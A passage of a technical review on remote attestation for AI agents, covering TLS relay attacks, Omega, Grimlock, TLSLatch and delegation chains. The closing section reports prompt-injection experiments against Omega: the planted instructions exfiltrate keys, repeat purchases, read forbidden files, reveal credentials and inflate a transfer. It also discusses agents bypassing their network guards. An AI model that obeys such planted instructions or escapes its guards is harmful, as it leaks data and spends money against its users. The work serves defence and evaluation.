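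Now M tries the relay again. M has one connection with A and another with T, and T's evidence contains H(cb) for the connection between M and T. A computes cb for the connection between A and M. The two connections have different key shares and messages, so their cb values differ and A rejects the evidence.

M could instead pass A's handshake messages to T unchanged. The values would then match, but M would know neither x nor y, so it could only relay the ticket without reading it. Stealing the private key of T's certificate doesn't help M either. With that key, M can pass as T in a new handshake, but to read the data M still has to choose a key share, which changes cb.

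The argument assumes that the measured program computes cb from a connection it is taking part in. If the program signs whatever value outside software gives it, M can give it the cb that M shares with A. The argument also assumes that the connection's secrets stay inside the TEE, so TLS must end there and not at the cloud provider's load balancer. Finally, it assumes that nobody has extracted the hardware's attestation key, since anyone holding that key could sign evidence for any connection.

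The exporter also doesn't prevent diversion. It shows that the client is connected to the attested machine, but the client still needs a certificate or some other check to tell whether that is the intended machine. Each binding covers only one connection, so an agent whose MCP requests reach different copies of a server needs new evidence for each new connection.

### Seven bindings that failed in ProVerif

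According to Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, an IETF area director (one of the officials who oversee working groups) asked for an exhaustive exploration of intra-handshake attestation. Sardar did this with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, using ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol. The user describes the protocol as rules for exchanging messages and states a property that should always hold. ProVerif then tries to prove the property for any number of simultaneous connections or to find a sequence of messages that violates it.

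The attacker in such a model controls the network and can read, change, drop and invent messages, but cannot break the cryptography. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) also lets the attacker learn the private key with which the server signs the handshake. In its model, the server is the attester and the only side that authenticates itself. The researchers started from a version in which they had already fixed diversion attacks, so any attack that ProVerif found would be a relay.

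The property they tested, slightly simplified, is

if the client accepts evidence ev with key k, and the server issued ev with key k′, then k = k′.

In a relay, the client shares k with the attacker while the genuine server shares k′ with the attacker, so the property fails. Sardar and colleagues tested the property at three levels. At level 1, k is the shared secret gˣʸ. At level 2, k is the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and it also depends on ClientHello and ServerHello. At level 3, k is the key that encrypts application data, and it depends on every message up to the server's Finished. A binding that achieves one level also achieves the levels below it.

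The study covered these candidates for the value in the evidence:

| Value in the evidence | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, original version |
| Client's attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast; Cocos AI; a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype; Meta's updated specification |
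| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

All of them failed. A nonce alone fails because M can pass it on, as in the message sequence above. The server's public key fails once M has stolen the matching private key. M runs the handshake with A using M's own key share, signs it with the stolen key, and supplies T's genuine evidence, which identifies the same public key that A sees. Combining the nonce with the public key also fails, because M can both pass on the nonce and use the stolen key.

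The early exporter is much weaker than the exporter described above, although it sounds similar. TLS derives it from the ClientHello alone, so the server contributes nothing to it, and it contains no secret unless the two sides already shared a key. Even the main competing design excludes it for these reasons.

Sardar and colleagues conclude that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 2 at most. Evidence that travels inside the server's handshake messages cannot reach level 3 because the application key depends on a hash of those messages, so the evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself.

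### Who was affected

Meta's Private Processing runs AI tools for WhatsApp in protected hardware. Contrast runs software containers in confidential VMs, and Cocos AI lets several parties compute on confidential data together. The security firm Trail of Bits thoroughly reviewed Meta's service before the ProVerif study but did not find the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues say that such reviews often include no formal analysis and so can miss corner cases.

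The flaw in Cocos AI received the public identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. It also states that an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key that Cocos AI generates for the server.

Edgeless Systems followed with an advisory in July 2026. Privasys, another confidential-computing company, published several advisories in early September and moved two of its TLS libraries to post-handshake attestation. By September, Sardar and colleagues counted Contrast and Meta's service as the remaining vulnerable implementations.

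Their tally of 14 published entries, some rated critical, overstates the number of separate problems. Three entries are different bodies' records of the same original flaw in Cocos AI. One critical entry, for Contrast, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions" and concerns the software a policy accepts, not the binding of evidence to a connection. The relay result doesn't depend on the tally. It passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 security conference, the models are public, and several IETF participants have reproduced it.

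### How likely is a leaked key?

Most of the practical disagreement is about the stolen private key. At the March meeting, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why anyone should study only the case where this key leaks, when a TEE that leaks one key might leak another. No binding helps if the attacker can read everything inside the TEE.

Sardar answered that keys can leak one at a time. An operator might generate the TLS key elsewhere and send it to the confidential VM at startup, leaving a copy outside. Sardar and colleagues later added weak random numbers as another way a key could be exposed. Certain AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and a TLS key made from such values could be guessable even though the attestation evidence was valid. They say that this does not show a compromise of any particular product.

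Markus Rudy, an engineer at Edgeless Systems, offered the Diffie–Hellman exchange as a counterexample to the idea that no security remains once private keys leak. The certificate key may last for months, while the Diffie–Hellman secrets x and y exist for one connection, so it is reasonable to want attestation to survive a leak of the certificate key. But the published attack requires such a leak, so a service whose certificate key stays in the TEE is not open to it.

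### Replies from Cocos AI and the competing draft

Cocos AI accepted the finding. Its *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's product among the vulnerable implementations and sets out a plan to change it. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, then announced a new design that reaches level 2 and, they say, resolves the original advisory, though level 2 is still too low by Sardar's standard.

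Cocos AI published two further advisories in August 2026. One reported that its software could accept evidence from AMD machines even when the binding field was empty or missing. No choice of binding value helps if the verifier doesn't check it. ProVerif cannot detect this kind of mistake because it analyses a model of the protocol, not the program that implements it.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, disagree about the design itself. They propose intra-handshake attestation with a different binding value:

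base = KDF(Hash(ClientHello … ServerHello))
binder = KDF(base, Hash(server's TLS public key))

where KDF is a standard function for deriving values. Each side puts fresh random numbers and a fresh key share into the handshake, so neither can make two connections produce the same binder. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this resists relays just as well as an exporter. It doesn't matter, in their view, that ClientHello and ServerHello are public, because evidence made for one connection fits no other. Sardar and colleagues reply that the binder contains no shared secret and therefore cannot prevent relays.

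Which side is right depends largely on who computes the binder. If the measured program computes it from a handshake it takes part in, M's connections with A and with T give different binders, and the relay fails even though every input is public. If the TLS software instead runs outside the TEE and passes in a binder to sign, M can compute the binder for its connection with A and submit that. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised host could use a TEE this way, and they require the TEE to check that the binder includes the public key matching the private key it holds. That check does not help once the private key has leaked, because M presents the same public key.

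An exporter value passed in from outside would have the same weakness, because M knows the secrets of its own connection with A. So the choice between a transcript and an exporter seems to matter less than whether the TLS software runs inside the measured boundary. Neither side has settled this with a formal proof. The seven mechanisms in the ProVerif study don't include this binder. Sheffer and colleagues argue informally that TLS's own security stays intact, but they acknowledge that this argument still needs formal validation.

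Sheffer and colleagues also want attestation inside TLS for practical reasons, so that application code doesn't have to change and security doesn't depend on it. With post-handshake attestation, every agent framework would have to correctly withhold data until attestation succeeds. Sardar and colleagues point out that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, and that if a system already checks after the handshake, another check during it only adds complexity. This argument is persuasive for connections that last for hours, but weaker for an agent that makes one short tool call and disconnects.

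Sardar is not neutral here, as the first-named author of the rival post-handshake proposal (Sardar 2026, *Application Layer Attestation*). But the two camps overlap, since Tirumaleswar Reddy of Nokia presented that proposal with Sardar and is also an author of Sheffer's draft.

### Where the IETF stands

The IETF chartered the SEAT working group on the condition that it would not change TLS's existing messages or its *key schedule*, the steps by which TLS derives its keys. The group's chairs found the first version of the intra-handshake proposal out of scope. In March 2026, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues said in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125* that a revised version fitted the charter because it carried the evidence in an extension to the certificate message and separated the binder from the key schedule. Sardar objected that the revision still modified the key schedule.

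Both sides asked the group to adopt their drafts, but the chairs declined to choose yet. The group would first adopt a document on use cases, then compare the proposals against it before adopting a solution. In a poll at the IETF meeting, six participants thought the use-case document was ready, none thought it wasn't, and 13 had no opinion. Only seven of the 26 who answered had read the latest intra-handshake draft.

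None of these documents had become a working-group draft by the summer. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), which has authors from both camps, was still an individual submission in its June version, as were the July version of the post-handshake proposal and the August version of the intra-handshake one. An older intra-handshake draft was withdrawn by its authors in July after the relay findings. Developers who want attested channels for agents therefore have no IETF standard to follow, and several of the designs they might copy have known flaws.

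### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, which Gu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, ties attestation to a connection without changing the application or its TLS library. They start by separating two things that an attacker may need: the credential that identifies the service, and the secret that lets a machine read what the client sends. Many older designs use one private key for both, so whoever steals the credential also gets past the attestation. TLSLatch instead binds the evidence to the server's key share for the current connection:

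b = H(server role, group, gʸ)

where "group" names the mathematical setting of the key exchange. A small program inside the confidential VM watches network traffic, notes each gʸ that a local TLS connection sends out, and requests evidence containing b. It never accepts a value of gʸ from a caller. On the client's machine, another program lets ClientHello through and then holds all further outgoing traffic until it has verified the evidence against the gʸ that the client received.

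Gu and colleagues give a written proof, which no proof checker has verified, for an attacker who controls the network and holds the server's certificate key. If the client's secret request consists of ℓ random bits, the chance that this attacker gets the client to accept the connection and then recovers the request is at most

2⁻ℓ + a negligible amount,

so the attacker can do essentially no better than guess. They assume that nobody can forge evidence, that the approved software generates y inside the TEE and keeps it there, that the client really does hold its data until both checks pass, and that TLS 1.3 encryption is secure. The second assumption carries most of the weight. Gu and colleagues say themselves that watching packets does not prove that y stays confined.

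The value gʸ is public, so if these assumptions hold, TLSLatch is a counterexample to the claim that a binding needs a shared secret. But TLSLatch doesn't stop a diversion attack, in which the attacker has both the certificate key and a protected machine that the client's policy accepts. Only a stricter policy about which machines the client accepts can prevent this. The proof also excludes resumed connections, which skip the full key exchange.

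On test machines with Hygon processors, a Chinese brand that supports confidential VMs, the check added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a small request. The processor needs over three milliseconds to generate each report, which limited one server to about 270 new connections a second. A batch mode raised this to almost 2,900 by checking many connections together, but confirmation then took more than four seconds on average. With that delay, an agent would have sent its ticket to the wrong machine well before its software detected the error.

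### What Omega's proof establishes

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* presents Omega, a system with a machine-checked proof of an attestation protocol designed for agents. The proof was done in the Tamarin prover, which, like ProVerif, works on symbolic models. The model includes unlimited numbers of users and Omega machines, and an attacker who controls the network and can also take over participants and learn their secrets.

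Omega's hardware signs the user's nonce together with a hash of a fresh Diffie–Hellman public key, and the two sides then derive a shared key. The first result, proved with Tamarin, is that if a user trusts a key s for a certain Omega configuration, then an Omega machine in that configuration established s, and the attacker never learns s. This rules out a relay in which the attacker reads the traffic.

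The second result is about the agent's output. Let r be the user's request with its policy, d the result, c_G the configuration of the Omega machine, and c_app the required application, model, data and agent policy. The property is

for all r, d, c_G and c_app: if the user accepts d as the answer to r, and r requires c_app, then a machine in configuration c_G earlier computed d for r using c_app, and the attacker never learns r or d.

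The analysis took about 200 seconds. It leaves availability out of scope, because an attacker who controls the network can always drop messages. It assumes that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that Omega has secure attested channels to the registry that supplies its agents and models. The ProVerif study shows that developers can't take the second assumption for granted, since several products sold as attested TLS did not provide such a channel. The analysis also uses separate models for platform attestation and agent execution, so neither model covers faults in how the two phases fit together.

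Other formal work examines the programs that supply input to the attested endpoint. Any program on the same machine may be able to call an *enclave*, the part of an application that Intel SGX protects. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out that the enclave's evidence stays valid even when a malicious program supplies the enclave's inputs. They add a measured background program that checks the caller, and evaluate the protocol with Tamarin. Their guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can modify the operating system's kernel after startup.

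None of these proofs covers an agent's choices, and Omega's second property shows why. It holds *for all* d, so it cannot distinguish a good result from a bad one. For the invoice agent, d may be a receipt for the supplier's account or, if the white text misled the model, for the fraudster's. The property is true in both cases because the approved machine computed d from r with the approved model.

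A larger model of the protocol would not change this. Tamarin and ProVerif treat the content of a message as a symbol with no meaning. Proving that the agent pays only real suppliers would require a mathematical description of how the language model turns an invoice into a payment request, and nobody can write one for the models that agents use. A policy gate's rules, however, are short enough to include in the protocol model. A proof covering both the protocol and the gate could then show that every payment request on this connection passed the supplier check.

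## Prototype systems for agents and what they cost to run

A proof about an attested channel is only useful if the agent uses that channel. Many agents can write and run code, so an agent misled by a document could send the data to another server over an ordinary connection. An honest agent may also skip a check by accident, because developers often write the code for identity and permissions into the agent itself.

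Grimlock and Omega both move these decisions out of the agent. Grimlock sends all of an agent's network traffic through a guard program, while Omega gives the agent no direct network access. In both designs the evidence covers only one connection or one machine, so it is not enough for a chain of agents run by different companies.

### One message through Grimlock

Grimlock, published by Wu and colleagues in May 2026, keeps agents and guards in separate confidential VMs, with one guard per host. It redirects traffic using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, for example whenever a process opens a connection.

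Suppose an invoice agent, A, wants agent B on another host to check a supplier.

1. A's program calls the standard function for opening a network connection, connect(), with B's address. The program needs no changes to work with Grimlock.
2. eBPF redirects the traffic to the guard on A's host. The guard records which agent opened the connection, where it leads, a hash of the permissions A is requesting, and an expiry time.
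3. That guard sets up a TLS 1.3 connection with the guard on B's host. The guards authenticate each other at first contact and may reuse the result later.
4. The guards derive a value from the connection with a TLS exporter. B's guard returns TEE evidence that contains a hash of this value.
5. A verifier checks the evidence against a preset policy and issues a *scope token*, a short-lived statement of what A may ask of B on this connection.
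6. B's guard checks the token's permissions, recipient and expiry time, and confirms that it belongs to this connection. Only then does it pass the decrypted message to B.

The guards feed the intended recipient, the requested permissions and a fresh nonce into the exporter. If someone changes the request from reading supplier records to paying a supplier, the exporter value changes and the old evidence no longer matches it.

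As a result, A doesn't choose its route, hold the connection's keys, run the attestation check or decide its own permissions, but it still writes the message. If A's token allows payments to any account, and A has picked up a fraudster's account number from white text in an invoice, its payment request passes all six steps. A token that listed permitted accounts would block this payment, but Wu and colleagues don't specify how detailed the permissions can be.

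### Which kernel enforces the redirection

Wu and colleagues claim that an agent cannot bypass the guard, but this holds only if the eBPF programs run in the kernel inside the agent's own confidential VM, where attestation can cover them. If the programs ran in the host's kernel, the infrastructure provider could remove them, and Wu and colleagues treat the host's network and the surrounding infrastructure as untrusted. They say that the evidence covers the VM's boot chain, the guard and the kernel's encryption functions, but they don't explicitly include the eBPF programs.

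If the programs run there, the agent shares a kernel with the mechanism that restrains it. An agent that exploited a kernel bug could remove the redirection without changing any measurement. It still couldn't get a scope token without the guard, so other guarded agents would refuse its messages, but it could send the company's invoices to any ordinary internet server. The relying party therefore has to trust this kernel to withstand whatever code the agent runs.

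The link between the agent's VM and its guard is another weak point. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAEC* that existing confidential VMs can exchange data only through memory that the hypervisor can access. Wu and colleagues describe encryption between the two guards, but not between an agent and its own guard. Without encryption on that link, the host could read the message before it reached the attested channel.

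Wu and colleagues report no evaluation of Grimlock, including any measurement of the delay its guards add or test of whether an agent can get around them. TLSLatch's check of each new connection took only a few milliseconds, but on different hardware and without issuing tokens. That result makes a short delay per connection plausible for Grimlock but doesn't establish it. Running every agent in its own confidential VM probably adds more overhead than the connection checks.

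### Omega puts many agents in one confidential VM

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (December 2025) describes Omega, a system designed by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and in Lisbon. Before designing it, they measured the overhead of running each agent in its own confidential VM. A confidential VM took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's SEV-SNP supports only about 500 on one machine. They also simulated 10,000 agents on 64 machines, using 12 hours of request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With one confidential VM per agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds to start, 22.5 times as long as with containers, which are isolated processes that share the host's kernel.

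Omega instead runs many agents in a single confidential VM. AMD's processors can divide such a VM into privilege levels, and the hardware stops less privileged code from touching memory reserved for more privileged code. Omega uses three levels:

- Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small monitor with a virtual TPM that records what the rest of the system loads.
- Level 1 holds the platform and the orchestrator, which start the agents, carry their messages and check each message against a policy.
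- Level 2 holds the agents and the programs that serve language models.

An agent in Omega can only reach a tool, another agent or the disk by sending the platform a request. It has no connection for eBPF to redirect, so it would have to break out of its sandbox to avoid the policy check.

The privilege levels protect the platform from the agents but not the agents from one another, because all agents run at level 2. The platform separates them by giving each its own region of memory. The platform runs on Linux, so a serious kernel bug could expose every agent in the VM. The same bug would expose only one agent if each had its own confidential VM.

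The models run on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The platform checks the GPU's attestation evidence and sets up an encrypted link to the GPU before sending any data. Agents that use the same model share one copy, which they can query but cannot read.

Omega also encrypts agents' long-term memory and uses a counter to protect it against rollback. These measures would cover the invoice agent's own notes about what it has paid, but not the list in an outside payment tool.

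### Attesting only what has changed

Evidence about an agent's answer must cover the hardware, the platform, the model, the agent's code and the request itself. Measuring all of these for every request would be slow, so Omega uses *differential attestation*, which remeasures each part only when it changes.

The user first attests the platform and sets up an encrypted session, using the signed key exchange that the Tamarin proof covers. The processor's report also contains a hash of the GPU's evidence, so one signature ties the CPU, the GPU and the session together. The user does this once and reuses the session for every later request.

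When someone first uses an agent, Omega measures the agent's code, policy, model and any fine-tuned adapters, and stores these measurements in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, then combines these with the stored measurements and the user's new nonce in a new report.

The researchers averaged the time for each part over 100 runs:

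| Part | Attestation time | When Omega repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once per user |
| Model | 15.6 s | When it loads a model |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When it loads an agent |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | Every request |

Attestation takes almost 26 seconds for the first request, when nothing is cached, and about 0.2 seconds for each later one. A hundred requests to the same agent would take about 45 seconds of attestation, compared with about 43 minutes without caching. Larger models would take longer to measure, because the system has to hash the whole file.

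Reusing a stored measurement assumes that nothing has since altered the model or the measurement. The hardware's privilege levels are supposed to protect stored measurements from the agents.

### Omega's speed, and what the prototype left out

The researchers measured Omega's speed by running agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as shops and forums, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared Omega with three setups in which each agent had its own container, ordinary VM or confidential VM. The containers and ordinary VMs used a GPU without confidential mode, so neither protected data from the infrastructure provider.

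| Omega's result | Against containers | Against ordinary VMs | Against one confidential VM per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up time for an agent | 3.3 times as long | 65 times shorter | 181 times shorter |
| Time per step of a task | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5–20% shorter |
| Time to the model's first output (Omega: 31.3 ms) | 20.4 ms | 22.7 ms | 31.8 ms |
| Peak memory with idle agents | 1.54 GiB more | 5.7 times less | 10.6 times less |

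Omega's start-up time works out at about a tenth of a second. Messages between agents were three to seven times faster than in the other setups, because agents in the same VM can exchange data through shared memory instead of web requests. Checking a tool call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with the 1.67 seconds a larger model needed to answer a request in the same test.

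These results strongly support putting agents together when each runs only briefly. For long tasks, start-up time matters much less because the model and tools take most of the time. The task times also exclude the time Omega needs to calculate its measurements, so a user who wants evidence has to add the attestation times above.

The tested prototype lacked the privilege-level isolation and trusted boot that the design depends on, so it had no hardware barrier between the agents and the orchestrator that polices them. The researchers separately estimated the time that switching between privilege levels would add. Switching and returning took about 0.01 milliseconds, and an agent called the platform three times at the start and twice per step, so they expected the switches to add at most 0.03% to a task's running time.

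That estimate is believable for the switches, but it doesn't cover trusted boot or managing memory permissions. Most of the measured advantage comes from sharing one VM, so a complete system would probably keep it. How well the isolation would hold is much less certain, because the researchers didn't test whether a hostile agent could break out of its sandbox. The formal proof of Omega's protocol doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it assumes the platform behaves correctly.

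### What A's check of B establishes about C

Omega's evidence covers agents in one VM. Forough and colleagues note that this evidence does not fully establish where results came from, or how fresh they are, across long chains of delegation.

Suppose the invoice agent, A, asks a supplier-checking agent, B, for advice, and B asks a credit-data agent, C, which another company runs. The user has verified A, A has verified B, and B has verified C. Each of them used its own policy:

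user → A under policy p₁
A → B under policy p₂
B → C under policy p₃

If the software in A and B performs its checks correctly, the user may conclude that C satisfied p₃ when B checked it. This is a statement about B's standards. To conclude that C meets the user's own standards, the user also needs to know that

every machine that satisfies p₃ also satisfies p₁.

This might be false for many ordinary reasons. B might accept processors with outdated firmware, or any program that C's company has signed. It might have checked C hours before sending the data. C might also have passed the question to a fourth agent that nobody else knows about. If a language model in B chooses which agent to ask, B's measurement may not identify C.

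Trust can pass along the chain in the special case where B's measured code includes C's exact reference value and refuses to contact anything else, because B's hash then also fixes C's. A company that controls all three agents could build its system this way, but every update to C would require a new version of B, whose new hash would require a new version of A. This would hardly be workable for companies that update their agents independently.

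*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes a related argument about a chain of agents that starts with a human. If one agent in the middle has a valid certificate but secretly runs a different model and signs the output, every later agent works on data that nobody can trace back to the human with cryptographic certainty. Checking the later agents more carefully doesn't help, because they may be processing bad data correctly.

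Some designs accept uncertainty and calculate a score. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents sign statements of how confident they are, from 0 to 1, that another agent has some capability. The score for an agent further away is

trust(A, C) = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − d^|p| · ∏ wᵢ),

where p runs over the paths from A to C, |p| is the number of links in a path, wᵢ is the confidence on each link, and d is a discount, normally 0.5. If A gives B a confidence of 0.9 and B gives C the same, C's score is 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.2. A second path like this raises it to 0.36.

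*NostrAgent* calls these statements attestations, but they are signed opinions and contain no hardware evidence. The formula also treats the two paths as independent, although both agents might recommend C because they read the same misleading description.

### What a compound attestation would have to carry

A user who doesn't want to depend on B's standards needs evidence about the whole chain. Forough and colleagues call this *compound attestation* and treat it as an open problem. It would have to cover five things:

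- **Integrity:** which software ran on A, B and C.
- **Provenance:** which agent produced each result, and from which inputs.
- **Freshness:** proof that the evidence belongs to this request and not an earlier one.
- **Revocation:** whether anyone has withdrawn a key, a certificate or a software version in the chain.
- **Delegation scope:** what each agent had permission to ask of the next.

Most of this could fit into nested signatures. For example, the user could send a nonce n down the chain. C's hardware would sign

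e_C = Sign(C's measurements, H(n, C's input, C's output, C's permissions)),

and B's hardware would include C's evidence in its own:

e_B = Sign(B's measurements, H(n, B's input, B's output, B's permissions, e_C)).

A would do the same with e_B. The user could then compare every measurement with their own reference values, and nobody could replace C's evidence without invalidating B's. The user would also need to check separately for revocation when verifying the chain, because a company may withdraw a software version after the hardware has signed.

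The added time would probably be acceptable. If each platform needed 0.2 seconds to attest its input and output, as Omega does, a chain of five would add about a second per request. Getting the companies to cooperate would be harder. The user needs reference values for programs from companies they have never dealt with, and B's company may not want to reveal which data suppliers it uses or what it asks them.

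In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) built the parts for provenance and authorisation. Each company's runtime signs a hash of every output it releases, and further evidence shows that both companies authorised the delegation. They tested a workflow in which one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called an MCP tool and returned a model's answer. The evidence added 42 milliseconds to the workflow's average time, raising it from 771 to 813. All 30 tasks passed verification, and the verifier rejected a claim that only the second agent's key supported.

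Signatures across a chain add little overhead. But Liu and Yu assume that each company's runtime is trustworthy, and a user would want hardware evidence of that. They also note that a signed output may still be the result of prompt injection.

*Sharing is caring* (2026) addresses the hardware side with MICA, a system for pipelines of TEE components that don't trust each other. Its policies and attestation cover the whole pipeline and are meant to keep data confidential without requiring anyone to trust the code inside each TEE. In the invoice chain, such a policy could let B use the company's records but not pass them to an outsider, though B could still give bad advice about the supplier.

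### What InterSAGE and CAEC add

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on permissions and proposes a registry that signs an identity card for each agent. The card contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's key, a hash of the agent's code and the login of the person who deploys it.

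When a parent agent creates a child agent, the child can receive only permissions that the parent already has:

S_child ⊆ S_parent.

If A may read invoices, contact suppliers and make payments, it can give B permission only to read invoices. B then cannot give C permission to pay, even if a document in B's context persuades it to try. When two existing agents connect, their session gets only the permissions that appear on both cards, and the receiving agent's policy can reduce these further.

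InterSAGE does not use hardware evidence of what code is running. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the agent's card, not when the agent runs. In what Zou and colleagues call "mutual attestation", each agent signs a random number to show that it can use the key on its card. Software called the kernel, which is not necessarily the operating system's kernel, holds this key. Developers may keep the key in a TEE, which is the strictest of three options. The weakest is an ordinary file with restricted access.

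The procedure also seems to have two flaws as written. First, each agent signs a number it chose itself, not one the other agent chose. Somebody who recorded B's reply to another agent could therefore present it to A, and A could not tell that it was old. Second, the agents calculate their shared secret by hashing the two numbers and two signatures they have just exchanged. An eavesdropper could calculate the same secret unless another encrypted connection already protected the exchange. These mistakes would be easy to fix, and formal analysis would probably catch them. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed tests and attack tests for later.

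CAEC does use hardware evidence, but for a narrower purpose. It lets confidential VMs on one machine share memory that the hypervisor cannot read. It runs on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which calls these VMs *realms*. Two realms set up shared memory as follows:

1. The owner of each realm checks the signed evidence of the other realm. The evidence includes a unique identifier that Arm's firmware assigned to that realm.
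2. Each owner gives the approved identifier to their own realm.
3. One realm offers a region of its memory to the other by naming this identifier, and the other accepts by naming the first realm's identifier.
4. The firmware checks that both have agreed, and then gives the second realm access.

The firmware never reuses an identifier, so the host cannot shut down an approved realm and start a malicious one under the same identifier.

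Abdollahi and colleagues have each owner check the other realm directly, so their design does not depend on passing trust along. If realm A shares a region of memory with realm B, B cannot admit realm C to that region. A would have to name C, and A's owner would first have to check C's evidence. The firmware controls which realms can access the region but not what they do with the data, so B can still copy the data into a different region that it shares with C.

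Sharing memory this way avoids the overhead of encryption. In tests, CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through memory visible to the hypervisor, with the largest gains for large messages. When two or three realms shared one language model, total memory use fell by 17% to 44%.

These speeds are approximate because no commercial processor supported Arm CCA at the time. Abdollahi and colleagues checked that the system worked on Arm's emulator, then measured its speed on an ordinary Arm board, using software to imitate the protected environment. They also conclude that AMD's SEV-SNP could not support CAEC without hardware changes, because SEV-SNP ties each protected page of memory to a single VM. Intel's TDX might support it with changes to Intel's firmware.

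The two designs cover different parts of a compound attestation:

| Requirement | InterSAGE | CAEC |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware evidence of running code | No | Yes, for each realm |
| Provenance | Signed, linked log of each agent's actions | Identifies the realms that share a region |
| Freshness | Random numbers and expiry times, with the flaw above | New identifier for every new realm |
| Revocation | Revoking a parent's card also revokes its children's cards | The realm that offered the memory can withdraw access |
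| Delegation scope | A child's permissions stay within its parent's | Read-only or read-write access to one region |
| Works between machines | Yes | No |

A developer could combine InterSAGE's permissions with hardware evidence by having the registry issue short-lived cards only to agents that have just passed remote attestation. B could then check from C's card that C runs approved software and has permission to answer credit questions. But the user would still need to agree with the registry about which software to approve. C could also give a fraudulent supplier a good credit rating without exceeding its permissions.

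## Attack experiments on agents with attestation, certificates and policy rules

Four groups have tested their designs for protecting agents against attacks, and all four report that their design stopped or detected most or all of them. Each design combines several mechanisms, few of which are remote attestation, so the results can't be used to judge attested channels without knowing which mechanism stopped each attack.

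### How an Omega policy rule works

Omega, which runs many agents in one confidential VM, applies its policy rules to the messages agents send to tools and other agents, but not to their requests to a language model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* explains that the model may produce a bad plan, but the agent can act on it only by sending messages that the rules check.

A rule consists of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". The conditions can test where a message is going, which function it calls and with what arguments, how often the agent has called that function, and whether the user approves. The agent's developer can leave blanks in the rules, such as a list of permitted email addresses, for the user to fill in with each request. Omega translates the rules into the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates such rules. The check runs in the orchestrator,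 where agents can't read or change it.

In one test, the user types "Buy me a guitar", but an attacker has planted an instruction in the agent's context to buy guitars only in pairs. Slightly simplified, the rule is

allow if server ∈ approved servers, and function = buy_item, and numCalls(buy_item) ≤ 1.

If the agent follows the planted instruction and calls buy_item twice, the first call meets all three conditions, so Omega forwards it to the shop. The second call would raise the count to two, so Omega blocks it and returns an error to the agent, even if the model is still acting on the claim that guitars come in pairs.

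The rule works because its author knew that this user wanted one guitar. It would wrongly block a user who wanted two. It would also miss the attack if the shop's function accepted a quantity, because one call could then order both guitars. The author could also limit the quantity, but would have to anticipate this case.

### Five attacks on Omega

The researchers used 20 user prompts for each of five attack types and ran the test ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so each percentage below is based on 200 attempts.

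| Attack type | Planted instruction | What the rule checks | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email the contents of a file of secret keys to an outsider | Servers, files and recipients | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated calls | Buy a second guitar | Number of purchases | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden files | Read a file that the agent's instructions put off limits | List of permitted files | 100% | 0% |
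| Privilege escalation | Show the user's credentials | List of permitted tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changed plan | Add 1,000 to a transfer of 125 dollars | User's confirmation | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The test of forbidden files is the most informative because it compares two ways of keeping an agent from opening a certain file. The attack succeeded every time when the prohibition was in the agent's instructions, and never when ordinary code enforced it.

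The zeros are weaker evidence about new attacks, because the researchers wrote each rule for the attack it had to stop. A rule that permits only one purchase will block a second one every time. The test confirms that Omega applies its rules correctly, but not that a developer would write the right rules before seeing the attack.

The tools were also simulations that recorded whether they had received a harmful call. This is more reliable than the original benchmark's method of using a language model as the judge, but it would miss a leak through a route the researchers hadn't anticipated.

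In the transfer test, Omega asks the user before it sends any money. The researchers put the zero reported for this test in brackets because it depends on the user's answer, and they didn't test real users. A user who sees only a request to approve a transfer may well accept, since they did ask for one. Omega's language can express a rule requiring the amount to equal 125, which would have stopped this attack without relying on the user's attention.

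The researchers left out attacks that they consider impossible by design, such as *tool poisoning*, which hides instructions in a tool's description. They list attestation of tools as the defence, but attestation would only reveal a change to an approved tool, not instructions that its publisher planted from the start.

The researchers also counted how often the agent made the correct tool call:

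| Model | Clean context | Poisoned context | Poisoned context with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
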